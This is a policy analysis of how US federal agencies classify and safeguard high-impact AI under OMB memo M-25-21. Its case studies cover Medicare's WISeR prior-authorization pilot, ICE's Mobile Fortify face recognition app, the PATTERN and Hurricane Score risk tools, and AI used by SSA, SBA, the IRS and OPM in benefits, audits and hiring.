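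The way CMS pays the companies adds to this concern. They receive a share of the savings from their reviews, and Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that GAO found CMS calculates this share from requests "that did not result in a paid claim". If a patient gives up on a treatment, CMS could therefore count it as a saving.

To guard against unjustified refusals, CMS audits decisions, can remove companies that decide inaccurately, makes companies bear the cost of resubmissions, and pays nothing for refusals overturned on appeal. It also cuts payments to companies with low quality scores. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says records it obtained show that this cut is only 5% to 10%.

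A 10% cut may be too small to deter unjustified refusals. Suppose a company earns $900,000 from justified refusals and another $150,000 from unjustified ones that nobody overturns. After the cut, it receives $945,000, which is $45,000 more than if it had reviewed every case correctly. Ignoring the cost of resubmissions and the risk of removal, unjustified refusals are profitable whenever they add more than about 11% to the company's income. Audits and removal therefore have to provide most of the deterrent.

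### Is WISeR high-impact?

WISeR is not one of the two uses that HHS listed as high-impact, and it is unclear whether HHS listed it elsewhere in its inventory. It closely fits OMB's high-impact categories because it helps allocate care and control costs in public insurance. The use of private companies does not exempt WISeR, since M-25-21 covers AI that others run on an agency's behalf. In a May 2026 decision, GAO found that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. GAO also concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, as Hanson recounts.

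Where AI makes automatic approvals, its output is the entire basis for a decision about access to a government service. HHS could argue more plausibly that AI is not a principal basis for refusals, because a clinician reviews each one. But CMS does not explain in its public answers whether the clinician reaches a view before seeing the software's recommendation, or how long the review takes.

HHS could also call WISeR a pilot, which would exempt it from the minimum practices. But OMB exempts only pilots of limited scale and duration, and a six-year program in six states fits that description poorly. Doctors who skip prior authorization also still face a review before payment. WISeR should therefore probably count as high-impact.

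The classification would matter because each company runs its own proprietary algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. CMS would have to make sure that each of the six systems passed a test, and could check whether the same patient would get different answers in Ohio and Texas. CMS and Humata, one of the companies, declined to tell Bloomberg how Humata's algorithm works.

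### WISeR's results so far

Delays are the best-documented problem. EFF sued for CMS records, obtained about 1,000 pages, and found that companies had missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. In April, the University of Washington's medical system told Senator Cantwell's office that replies took 15 to 20 days on average. Before WISeR, they took one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. Almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for steroid injections.

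EFF published more than 800 further pages in October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, describe. They include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

| Company and state | What CMS found | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
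| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said it met deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal still not working a month after it was due to open | None in the released records |

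The letters are evidence that CMS was monitoring the companies and acting on what it found. But as Hanson points out, they don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Most of the faults concern letters and portals, and a company could fix them all without making its AI more accurate.

Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate could mean that CMS chose services with a lot of waste, that doctors sent incomplete paperwork, or that the reviews were wrong. CMS could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many refusals each company reversed after a resubmission or appeal, and how often clinicians overruled the software.

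The records also show that CMS launched the program before all the software was ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its system and would approve every request automatically until it had. This was a sensible precaution because it kept an untested tool from refusing anyone treatment. There were still delays, and in March Ohio doctors were still complaining that they couldn't get answers. According to EFF, some of Innovaccer's features remained unfinished or untested in April, the month of OMB's deadline for high-impact AI.

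Federal health officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The savings may be limited at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few people use the services involved. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on these services, and that spending has grown largely because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not change.

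Congress has not settled the program's future. In July, the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill to bar federal funding for it, but the bill stalled. The temporary funding law that left WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. If the program continues, CMS may add more services. A planning document from June 2025 discussed adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, for which a delay of 15 to 20 days could do much more harm.

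## Policing, prisons and immigration enforcement

A false alarm from an AI system used in law enforcement can lead to an arrest or extra months in prison, while one in a hospital usually leads to another test. DHS and the Justice Department reported 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses in 2025. Law enforcement was the most common use of AI at DHS, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

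OMB presumes that these uses are high-impact:

| Use | How an error could hurt someone |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification, such as face or fingerprint matching | Officers detain the wrong person |
| Identifying criminal suspects | Detectives pursue an innocent person while the offender stays free |
| Forecasting crime | Police patrol a neighborhood too heavily because of flawed arrest data |
| Risk scores, including for sentencing, parole and release | A prisoner who would not reoffend stays in longer |
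| Social media monitoring | An analyst treats a joke as a threat |
| Forensic searches of phones and other devices | The software overlooks a message that would clear a suspect |
| Risk assessments of foreign nationals | An officer detains someone who poses no risk |

The law enforcement category in M-25-21 also includes facial reconstruction from DNA, cyber intrusions and weapon detection. A separate category covers biometric searches in public places, even if the agency running them is not a police force.

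DHS exempted many uses on this list. In January 2026, it classified 51 of its active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", usually because the AI only supported a decision, FedScoop reported. Those 46 and the 32 Justice Department entries that shared one template sentence make up about 70% of such exemptions across the government. Outsiders have little evidence for judging the tools. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who found it "extremely difficult" to tell from Justice's inventory how good its AI is or who audits it.

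### How face recognition works

Face recognition software converts each photo into a list of numbers called a template, then scores how similar two templates are. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the software reports a match. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, for example by comparing a traveler with their passport photo. One-to-many matching compares a person with everyone in a database to identify them.

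One-to-many matching is harder because every face in the database is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people in a fraction *f* of comparisons, and the database holds *N* people. If someone who is not in the database is scanned, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If software makes one error per million comparisons and searches a database of a million people, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. With 12 million people, a false match is almost certain. To keep that chance at 0.3%, the software could make only one error in about 4 billion comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that this calculation does not fit algorithms that do more than a series of separate comparisons, so their error rates have to come from tests of actual searches.

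Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more people who are in the database. Officers also cannot read a similarity score as a probability. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some algorithms score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the match is right.

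In criminal investigations, police may run facial recognition searches without a similarity threshold. The software then lists the most similar faces for human review, even if the person in the photo is not in the database. A name at the top of the list is therefore much weaker evidence than a match above a strict threshold.

### What NIST's latest tests found

The best face recognition algorithms are very good at finding someone who is in the database. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST put his 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people, then had ten algorithms search for him using other photos. They ranked him first with a high score from several difficult images, including one in full profile and one taken 17 years after the portrait. Most or all of the algorithms failed on a few harder photos. This demonstration involved only one man, but wider tests also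 show large gains. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reported in August that its newest algorithm ranked first in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots and made over 40% fewer errors on border photos than its 2025 version.

According to Grother, this success depends on the agency having a recent leading algorithm and a reasonably clear photo, and on the person being in the database. Old software can be much worse. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two recent ones matched them easily. An agency therefore needs to know which version it is running, since a vendor's latest test score may be for a different one.

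Poor photos cause false matches as well as misses. Grother showed that very low-resolution images of two different people can get a high similarity score, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. Both problems are likely when an officer photographs someone in the street.

False matches are also much more common in some demographic groups. Grother compared photos of different men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. One algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 from Poland and one in 1,550 from Ghana, a rate roughly 15 times as high.

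NIST found large differences in one-to-many searches too. Using a database of about 350,000 people, it measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone. Among its examples, the rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. An agency can therefore greatly reduce the disparity by choosing a different algorithm.

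These ratios would change with a different database, because a larger group has more potential false matches. Group size explains part of the result for East Asian women, who outnumbered Eastern European women by more than three to one, but it cannot explain the result for West African women, whom Eastern European women outnumbered by almost three to one.

NIST attributes many misses to photography, such as poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False matches remain a problem even with better photos, because the algorithm may score different people's faces as more alike in one group than in another. The training data may have too few photos of the first group. Most systems use a single threshold for everyone, so the owner has to set it strictly enough for the group with the most false matches and accept more misses in the other groups.

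### How many matches would be wrong?

Suppose that officers scan 100,000 people in the street. Of these, 5% are in the database, and the software correctly matches 95% of them. The number of wrong matches then depends on the false alarm rate:

| | False alarm rate of 0.3% | False alarm rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct matches | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| People not in the database | 95,000 | 95,000 |
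| Wrong matches | 285 | 2,850 |
| Wrong matches, as a share of all matches | 6% | 38% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the second system as 97% accurate on people outside the database, even though more than a third of the matches an officer sees would be wrong. A false match rate as high as 3% is plausible if the photos are poor.

The share of matches that are wrong also depends on who gets scanned. If only 1% of the people scanned were in the database, 24% of matches would be wrong at the lower false alarm rate and 76% at the higher one. Officers who scan only people they already have good reason to suspect will probably get a smaller share of wrong matches than officers who scan a crowd.

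An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. If the rate is 0.1% for one group and 19 times higher for another, and the other assumptions are unchanged, 2% of matches are wrong in the first group and 28% in the second. An officer who has learned to trust the app on the first group would have no reason to suspect that it is wrong more often on the second.

The calculation leaves out people who are in the database but get matched to someone else. That error matters more as databases grow, because more of the people scanned have a photo on file and there are more lookalikes. An agency could measure all these errors by having officers use their work phones to photograph volunteers outdoors, some of whom are in the database and some not. NIST's demographic test cannot replace this trial, because it uses good-quality search photos taken in application offices.

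### Mobile Fortify

ICE has used the phone app Mobile Fortify since 20 May 2025 to identify people in the field. An agent photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the images through government matching systems using technology from the vendor NEC, and the app shows the agent possible matches with biographical details. According to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, the details can include immigration judges' decisions and whether the person has a deportation order.

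DHS classified the app as high-impact, so the seven minimum practices apply. ICE had been using the app for eight months when DHS published its *AI Use Case Inventory* in January 2026. The *Inventory* listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe, appeals and user feedback as still in progress. It also said that ICE would identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.

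The deadline had not passed, so these answers did not prove a violation. But ICE was using the app to identify people before it had worked out how the app could harm them or how they could contest a mistake. DHS completed many safeguard answers in July, but FedScoop did not report whether those included Mobile Fortify's. If the safeguards were still unfinished on 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app or obtained a waiver.

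ICE also wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models and referred readers to CBP's entry. CBP operates the models, so it is reasonable for CBP to test them, but M-25-21 applies to each use, and ICE uses them differently from CBP at the border. The app relies on systems such as CBP's Traveler Verification Service, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. A system that works well for a traveler facing a fixed camera could produce many more errors when an agent photographs someone who is turning away.

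DHS has publicly justified the app by saying that agents in the field often have limited information and would otherwise have to search several separate systems. The app could help agents with this, and it could also help a citizen without identification get released sooner after a correct match. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its inventory in January, April or July.

ICE's reported instructions to agents are a more serious concern. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By Thompson's account, quoted by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate. Such a rule would prevent agents from correcting the errors in the table above. It would also give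 the wrong result when the match is right but the immigration record is out of date, for example because the person has since become a citizen.

In at least one reported case, the app misidentified someone. Agents scanned a woman twice during the same encounter and got two different names, according to *Mobile Fortify*, an encyclopedia article. At least one name must have been wrong, and her lawyers say both were. The AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* page lists this case, which happened in Oregon, and a second in Minneapolis. In the Minneapolis case, a Border Patrol agent allegedly told a person observing immigration officers that face recognition had identified the observer. Three days later, the government reportedly revoked the observer's Global Entry, a fast-track travel membership. The second case is about how agents use a correct match, which an accuracy test would not cover.

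Two cases are not enough to estimate the error rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many scans agents have made. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used the app throughout a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. ICE could publish how many arrests followed a match and how many of those matches were wrong.

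ICE offers people no opportunity to decline or consent to a Mobile Fortify scan, according to its privacy threshold analysis, a preliminary review described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Agents can scan citizens, and ICE keeps all images for 15 years, including those that match nobody. Under the same analysis, the app required a privacy impact assessment, but ICE had not completed one specifically for Mobile Fortify, according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025).

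Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand law enforcement agencies an app that checks immigration status by scanning faces. Some local police already had access that month, according to Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. M-25-21 does not bind local police, but ICE should remain responsible when they carry out immigration checks on its behalf. Adding so many users, with different training and reasons for stopping people, would probably count as a significant modification that requires reassessment.

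Lawsuits are another route, but a court is unlikely to enforce M-25-21 directly because the memorandum gives the public no rights. A challenge would have to rely on other law, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures. Just Futures Law, in its material on the app, cites a complaint that the Illinois attorney general filed on 12 January 2026.

### The "investigative lead only" argument

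Agencies can argue that a match is not high-impact if investigators use it only as a lead. Under this argument, the software suggests a name, an investigator looks for other evidence, and any arrest rests on that evidence, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for the arrest. Das and colleagues found that DHS exempted one of its tools for this reason.

This argument is better than repeating OMB's definition, and it can be right. If a match leads a detective to a suspect whose fingerprints are on the stolen goods, the fingerprints justify the arrest. Police can use anonymous tips in the same way, even though many are wrong.

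Even when a department has a written policy, investigators may not look for other evidence. In 2024, police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to treat matches only as leads, and the detective did not adequately verify Vizcay Osorio's identity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits.

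The ruling concerns a local detective and came before a trial, so it does not settle how federal agents may use a match, but it does clarify an agency's choice. The argument that a match is only a lead may hold if the agency's officers always find independent evidence. If they sometimes arrest on the match alone, the use is high-impact and the arrests may be unconstitutional.

The other evidence also has to be independent of the match. If a detective shows the matched photo to a witness, the witness will probably agree that it looks like the thief even if the match is wrong, because the software chose that photo from millions for its resemblance to the thief. A phone record placing the person in the photo near the shop would be much stronger evidence.

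A lead can also cause harm without an arrest. Police may follow the person, question their employer or search their home. These actions can affect civil liberties, and the match may be the main reason for them. An agency that looks only at arrests could miss most of the decisions based on its AI's output.

Four kinds of evidence would test whether a tool really provides only leads:

1. **Case files without the match.** Reviewers read a random sample of files with the match removed and decide whether the remaining evidence justified the action.
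2. **Timing.** Logs show how long officers waited between the match and the action, and what they checked in between.
3. **Rejected leads.** The agency counts how often investigators rule out a matched person, and compares this with the expected rate of wrong matches.
4. **Planted errors.** Investigators receive some known false matches in training exercises that resemble real cases.

The first is probably the most informative. If reviewers read 200 arrest files and found that 20 lacked sufficient evidence without the match, the agency could estimate that between 7% and 15% of such arrests depended on the match. That estimate would be enough to reject the claim that officers use the tool only for leads.

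### PATTERN and the value of a statute

PATTERN estimates the risk that a federal prisoner will reoffend after release. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to develop such a system. PATTERN places each prisoner in one of four risk categories based on information such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programs, and it has separate versions for men and women. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programs, but generally need a minimum or low rating to use those credits to leave prison earlier.

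In 2024, the Justice Department classified both of its PATTERN entries as rights-impacting. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs, which includes the department's research agency, classified the tool as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which applies the scores, did not. The bureau's position is hard to defend, because the law ties prisoners' use of time credits to their risk category. Wardens can make exceptions, but the category is still a principal basis for the decision. OMB's list also explicitly includes determinations related to recidivism.

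The classification matters less than it would for most tools, because the First Step Act has its own testing requirement:

| | First Step Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the duty | Congress | OMB's director |
| When it applies | Whatever the tool's classification | Only if the agency classifies the use as high-impact |
| Testing | Validation every year | Before deployment, then monitoring with no set frequency |
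| Publication | The annual review | Short inventory answers, without test results |
| Demographic groups | Compare reoffending rates within each risk category | No separate duty to compare error rates |

The public knows more about PATTERN's errors than about those of most high-impact tools. The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review found that PATTERN predicted reoffending fairly well, with an area under the curve just below 0.8. But it overestimated the risk of general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners, and it underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups.

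These findings are compatible, because a tool can rank people well within each group and still overestimate the risk for one of them. Suppose 40% of white prisoners rated medium-risk reoffend, but only 32% of Black prisoners with the same rating do. Among 1,000 medium-risk prisoners from each group, 80 more Black prisoners than white prisoners would find early release harder to get even though they would not reoffend. A single accuracy score for the whole prison population would not reveal this.

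The Act requires the Justice Department to publish disparities but not to remove them, and its annual review leaves the department to decide how to change the tool. M-25-21 adds some useful requirements, including an impact assessment and a named official who accepts the risk. Prisoners would benefit from both sets of rules, but because of how the Bureau of Prisons classified its own use of the scores, only the statute applies to that use. A later section covers whether such disparities violate equal protection.

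### Hurricane Score

Congress never required a similar annual review of Hurricane Score, an ICE tool that rated how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases on a scale from one to five. Officers used the score to help set supervision terms. DHS wrote that the tool supported reviews "while maintaining individualized assessments" but did not explain how officers weighed the score against a person's circumstances.

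Measuring the tool's accuracy would have been difficult, because officers' response to a score can change the outcome. Suppose that 20% of people with high scores would abscond under light supervision, compared with 10% of people with low scores. If ICE supervises the high-scoring group strictly and halves its rate to 10%, both groups will abscond equally often, and the score will look useless even though it correctly identified the people at higher risk. Officers who watch high-scoring people more closely will also notice more of their missed appointments, which can make a poor score look accurate.

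ICE could have reduced the problem by comparing people with different scores who had the same supervision terms. For borderline cases, it could also have assigned the terms at random and measured how many people absconded. Random assignment would show whether stricter supervision reduced absconding, which matters more than whether the score was accurate. If stricter supervision made no difference for people rated four, ICE had no good reason to impose it on them.

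When DHS retired the tool in July 2026, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as intended. M-25-21 does not require agencies to revisit past decisions when they retire a tool, so some people could still be under stricter terms that officers set using the score. ICE could review those cases without the score, starting with people who were rated four or five.

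## Benefits, taxes, loans and federal hiring

Many AI tools in benefits, taxes, loans and hiring sort cases, and a person then decides each one. But an office with limited staff can't give every case the same attention, so the sorting helps determine who gets a quick approval, who waits and who faces an investigation.

| Tool | What it does | A mistake that is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security's fast track | Moves likely approvals to the front | A severely ill person stays in the ordinary queue |
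| Social Security's review models | Send doubtful decisions for a second look | A wrong denial never gets one |
| Loan fraud software | Flags suspicious loans | An honest borrower's loan resembles a fraud |
| Tax audit models | Score returns by risk | A tax cheat's return looks ordinary |
| Hiring tools | Summarize or rank applications | Nobody reads a good applicant's file |

### Social Security's fast track

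The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Its Quick Disability Determinations process uses a predictive model to screen new applications. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the model looks for claims where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available. Staff can approve some fast-track claims in days instead of months.

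The model speeds up approvals and does not deny claims, which makes it safer than most tools that affect benefits. Speed also matters a great deal to someone with a terminal illness. But the model can still lead to unequal treatment. SSA can probably get records quickly for a person who has used the same hospital for years, but it may not be able to do so for an equally ill person who has been to several clinics, who could then wait months longer.

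A high approval rate on the fast track would not show how many very ill claimants the model missed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimants are so ill that approval should be easy. The model selects 50 claims, 48 of them from this group, and staff approve only those 48. SSA could truthfully report that staff approved 96% of the model's selections, but 52 of the 100 would still be in the ordinary queue.

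SSA says it maintains accuracy on the fast track, but public figures on how many severe cases the model misses are hard to find. Two studies asked whether the process treats claimants consistently, which is a different question:

- SSA OIG's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012), an evaluation by the agency's inspector general, looked for claims with similar scores that might or might not get the fast track depending on which office handled them. If one office's cutoff were 75 and another's 85, a claimant who scored 80 would go to the front in the first and wait in the second.
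- SSA later hired the research company Abt Associates to look for bias by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex and age, according to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*.

Outsiders would struggle to test the model. SSA lists no download in the federal data catalog for the data it uses in special disability processing, saying the data could give people an "unfair advantage". The concern is reasonable, because applicants who knew what the model looks for could write their claims to match. But SSA could publish the model's miss rate without revealing how it scores claims. Staff eventually decide the claims that the model passes over, so SSA could count how many of those applicants had an obviously severe condition and how long they waited.

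### Models that look for wrong decisions

SSA also uses AI to check decisions staff have made. In an older inventory, SSA (2024) listed machine-learning models that identify the disability decisions most likely to be wrong and refer them to quality reviewers. One review covers approvals before SSA starts paying, and another covers denials.

Reviewing a denial a second time can save someone an appeal, while reviewing an approval again can delay or remove a benefit. Appeals are slow even though SSA had cut the time at the hearing stage to 265 days, its lowest level in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. The Social Security Act requires SSA to review at least half of state agencies' disability insurance approvals but sets no similar quota for denials, so SSA could meet its legal duty while missing many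 wrong denials.

To find out whether these models work, SSA would need to compare the decisions they select with a random sample. If reviewers found mistakes in 12% of the selected decisions and 4% of the random ones, the model's selections would be three times as likely to contain mistakes as decisions picked at random.

Another model in the 2024 inventory identifies high-risk online claims for staff to examine further before a decision. This extra review could delay an honest claimant who files an unusual application.

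SSA also plans to use AI while staff are still making the decision. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a project to flag potential problems in the reasons staff give for a decision and give them feedback in real time. The fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems, expects the project to improve accuracy and perhaps save thousands of working hours a year. The feedback could help staff correct a mistake before the claimant gets a denial letter, but a wrong flag could also lead them to change a correct decision. SSA should therefore test how staff respond to both correct and incorrect flags.

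### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small businesses, published no AI inventory until 12 March 2026, more than five years after the executive order that first required one. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, recounts what went wrong:

| Inventory year | What SBA had | What happened |
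|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | At least one reportable tool, which looked for fraud in pandemic loans | Officials thought they had nothing to report, but had not asked outside the Chief Information Officer's office |
| 2024 | An internal list of 21 uses | SBA promised to publish by December 2024 and didn't; officials could not explain why |
| 2025 | Seven pilots or earlier-stage projects | SBA published about six weeks after the government-wide date |

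The Small Business Administration had kept no record of its key decisions in 2024, and the staff responsible for the inventory had left. The agency paused all its AI in March 2025 while it reviewed its policies. The inventory it eventually published listed operational dates in 2025 for all seven entries, but officials told the Government Accountability Office that the projects had no end users yet and were not close to full implementation.

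GAO recommended that SBA write procedures for its inventory and assign people to carry them out. SBA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year, FedScoop reported.

A separate law for SBA could become more important after 2027, when the inventory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act ends, according to GAO. OMB's guidance has no end date, but a future director could withdraw it.

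### Was the Palantir pilot high-impact?

SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a fraud prevention pilot covering pandemic loans. In July, SBA (2026) announced a new phase of the work. The software analyzes large datasets, flags anomalies, looks for signs of coordinated schemes and helps investigators find leads. SBA estimates that fraud accounted for as much as 20% of the more than $1.2 trillion in pandemic aid, far too much for staff to examine by hand.

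The pilot was not in SBA's inventory. In an advisory made public on 28 September, SBA's inspector general concluded that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers told the inspector general that it did not qualify, but the inspector general pointed out that the model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop did not report the managers' reasons.

SBA could argue that it was right to leave the pilot out of its 2025 inventory because it did not sign the contract until January 2026. The contract date would not affect the pilot's classification, however, and SBA should have reconsidered both the omission and the classification when it expanded the work in July.

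The inspector general is probably right about the classification. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes fraud detection, and being suspected of fraud has serious consequences at SBA. By July, the agency had suspended more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers in five states, over loans worth more than $10 billion. These borrowers cannot get small business or disaster loans, or take part in a contracting program for disadvantaged businesses. SBA had also referred more than 560,000 borrowers suspected of fraud to the Treasury for collection.

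SBA did not attribute any of these suspensions or referrals to Palantir's software. The managers' view is easier to defend if investigators build each case from bank and tax records. But if a flag is enough to suspend a borrower, the software's output is a principal basis for cutting off access to credit. Testing is important either way because so many people are involved. If 5% of 150,000 suspensions were mistakes, 7,500 honest borrowers could be unable to get a loan after a flood.

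SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include listing every AI use across the agency and developing a better way to identify high-impact ones. Its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that SBA had not completed every OMB requirement and said it was "actively working" on governance and risk management. Accepting the recommendations does not by itself add safeguards to the pilot, and FedScoop did not report that SBA had changed its position on it.

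### Tax audits and the IRS inventory

In June 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 43 AI uses for tax compliance and fraud detection, 18 of them in operation. A March 2026 GAO review found that in most of these uses, AI scores a case or recommends an audit or investigation, and an official decides whether to go ahead. The score can still affect who faces an audit. The next section covers racial disparities in audits.

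The IRS's inventory is an unreliable source of information on these tools. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. The inventory stated no benefit for more than a quarter of the uses, and for nearly a tenth it did not indicate whether the use was active or what stage it had reached.

One IRS entry combined three uses of the same model. IRS built the model to help choose tax returns for research audits, but two other units now use it to choose returns for risk-based audits. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the uses had a similar goal. GAO disagreed because each use affects different taxpayers and could have different risks. GAO's view fits M-25-21 better, since an agency has to decide separately whether each use is high-impact.

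Some tools were missing altogether:

- IRS had not listed the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, which included biometric technology. Officials responsible for the contract said they didn't know ID.me was using AI. IRS began adding the entries after GAO raised the issue.
- The Criminal Investigation unit had not listed several tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. Its officials blamed unclear rules for 2024 and worried about revealing information outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses.

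The second omission is more serious, because OMB presumes that several law enforcement uses are high-impact. IRS can withhold sensitive tools from the public, but it can't check whether they have safeguards if its own AI team doesn't know about them. GAO suggested listing sensitive tools briefly in the main inventory and in more detail on a separate list.

Staff cuts made the problems worse. The IRS team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, and suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025. It then accepted entries that contained only a name, a contact and a business unit. The IRS also suspended central reviews of individual AI uses in March 2025. In February 2026, two months before OMB's deadline for safeguards, it resumed expert review for high-impact uses.

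The cuts could also make the audit models less accurate. IRS officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits, and so less data for retraining models when tax laws change. IRS would also have fewer audit results for checking whether a model's scores are still right.

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include better quality checks and a plan to fill gaps in AI skills. GAO (2026) published details of 57 IRS uses of AI that were suitable for release.

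### When is a hiring tool high-impact?

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it helps determine the terms of federal employment, and explicitly includes "pre-employment screening". On 27 August 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact if the agencies meet certain conditions.

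OPM wants agencies to hire faster. Filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, compared with a target of 80, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee*. OPM argues that human resources staff avoid AI because they would take the blame for misusing it, while others would benefit from faster hiring. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies.

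| | M-25-21 | OPM's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact, but typically not once the conditions are met |
| Main question | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Does the output or the official's own review justify the decision? |
| Human oversight | Does not exempt a use by itself | The same, but an independent review of the evidence generally does |
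| Leaving the category | Written notice to the Chief AI Officer | The same, with model wording |
| Authority | Binds agencies | Gives OPM's view; M-25-21 prevails if they conflict |

Kupor's reasoning is more careful than a claim that any human review is enough. For résumé screening, an official must examine the whole application and justify the decision from it, and the agency must check the AI's accuracy on samples. Agencies should treat a tool as high-impact if:

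- officials approve its output without checking the application themselves
- an official's reasons for rejecting someone only repeat the AI's reasons
- nobody can trace a score back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers
- a check of the file before a job offer influences the candidate's rating or ranking.

These conditions remove much of the time that AI summaries save. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and a full application takes ten minutes to read. An official would need about 67 hours to read them all and only about seven to spend a minute on each AI summary, but an official who does the latter is almost certainly relying on the summaries. If an agency reports a very large time saving at this stage, that is therefore evidence that its tool is high-impact.

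The conditions for scoring are looser. An official can certify a score after reviewing "in summary form" how the AI derived it, which could mean using one AI output to check another. Ranking also affects applicants who get little attention. If an official carefully reads the top 30 of 400 applications, the official's judgment may justify the choice among those 30, but the AI's ranking is the main reason the other 370 were not selected.

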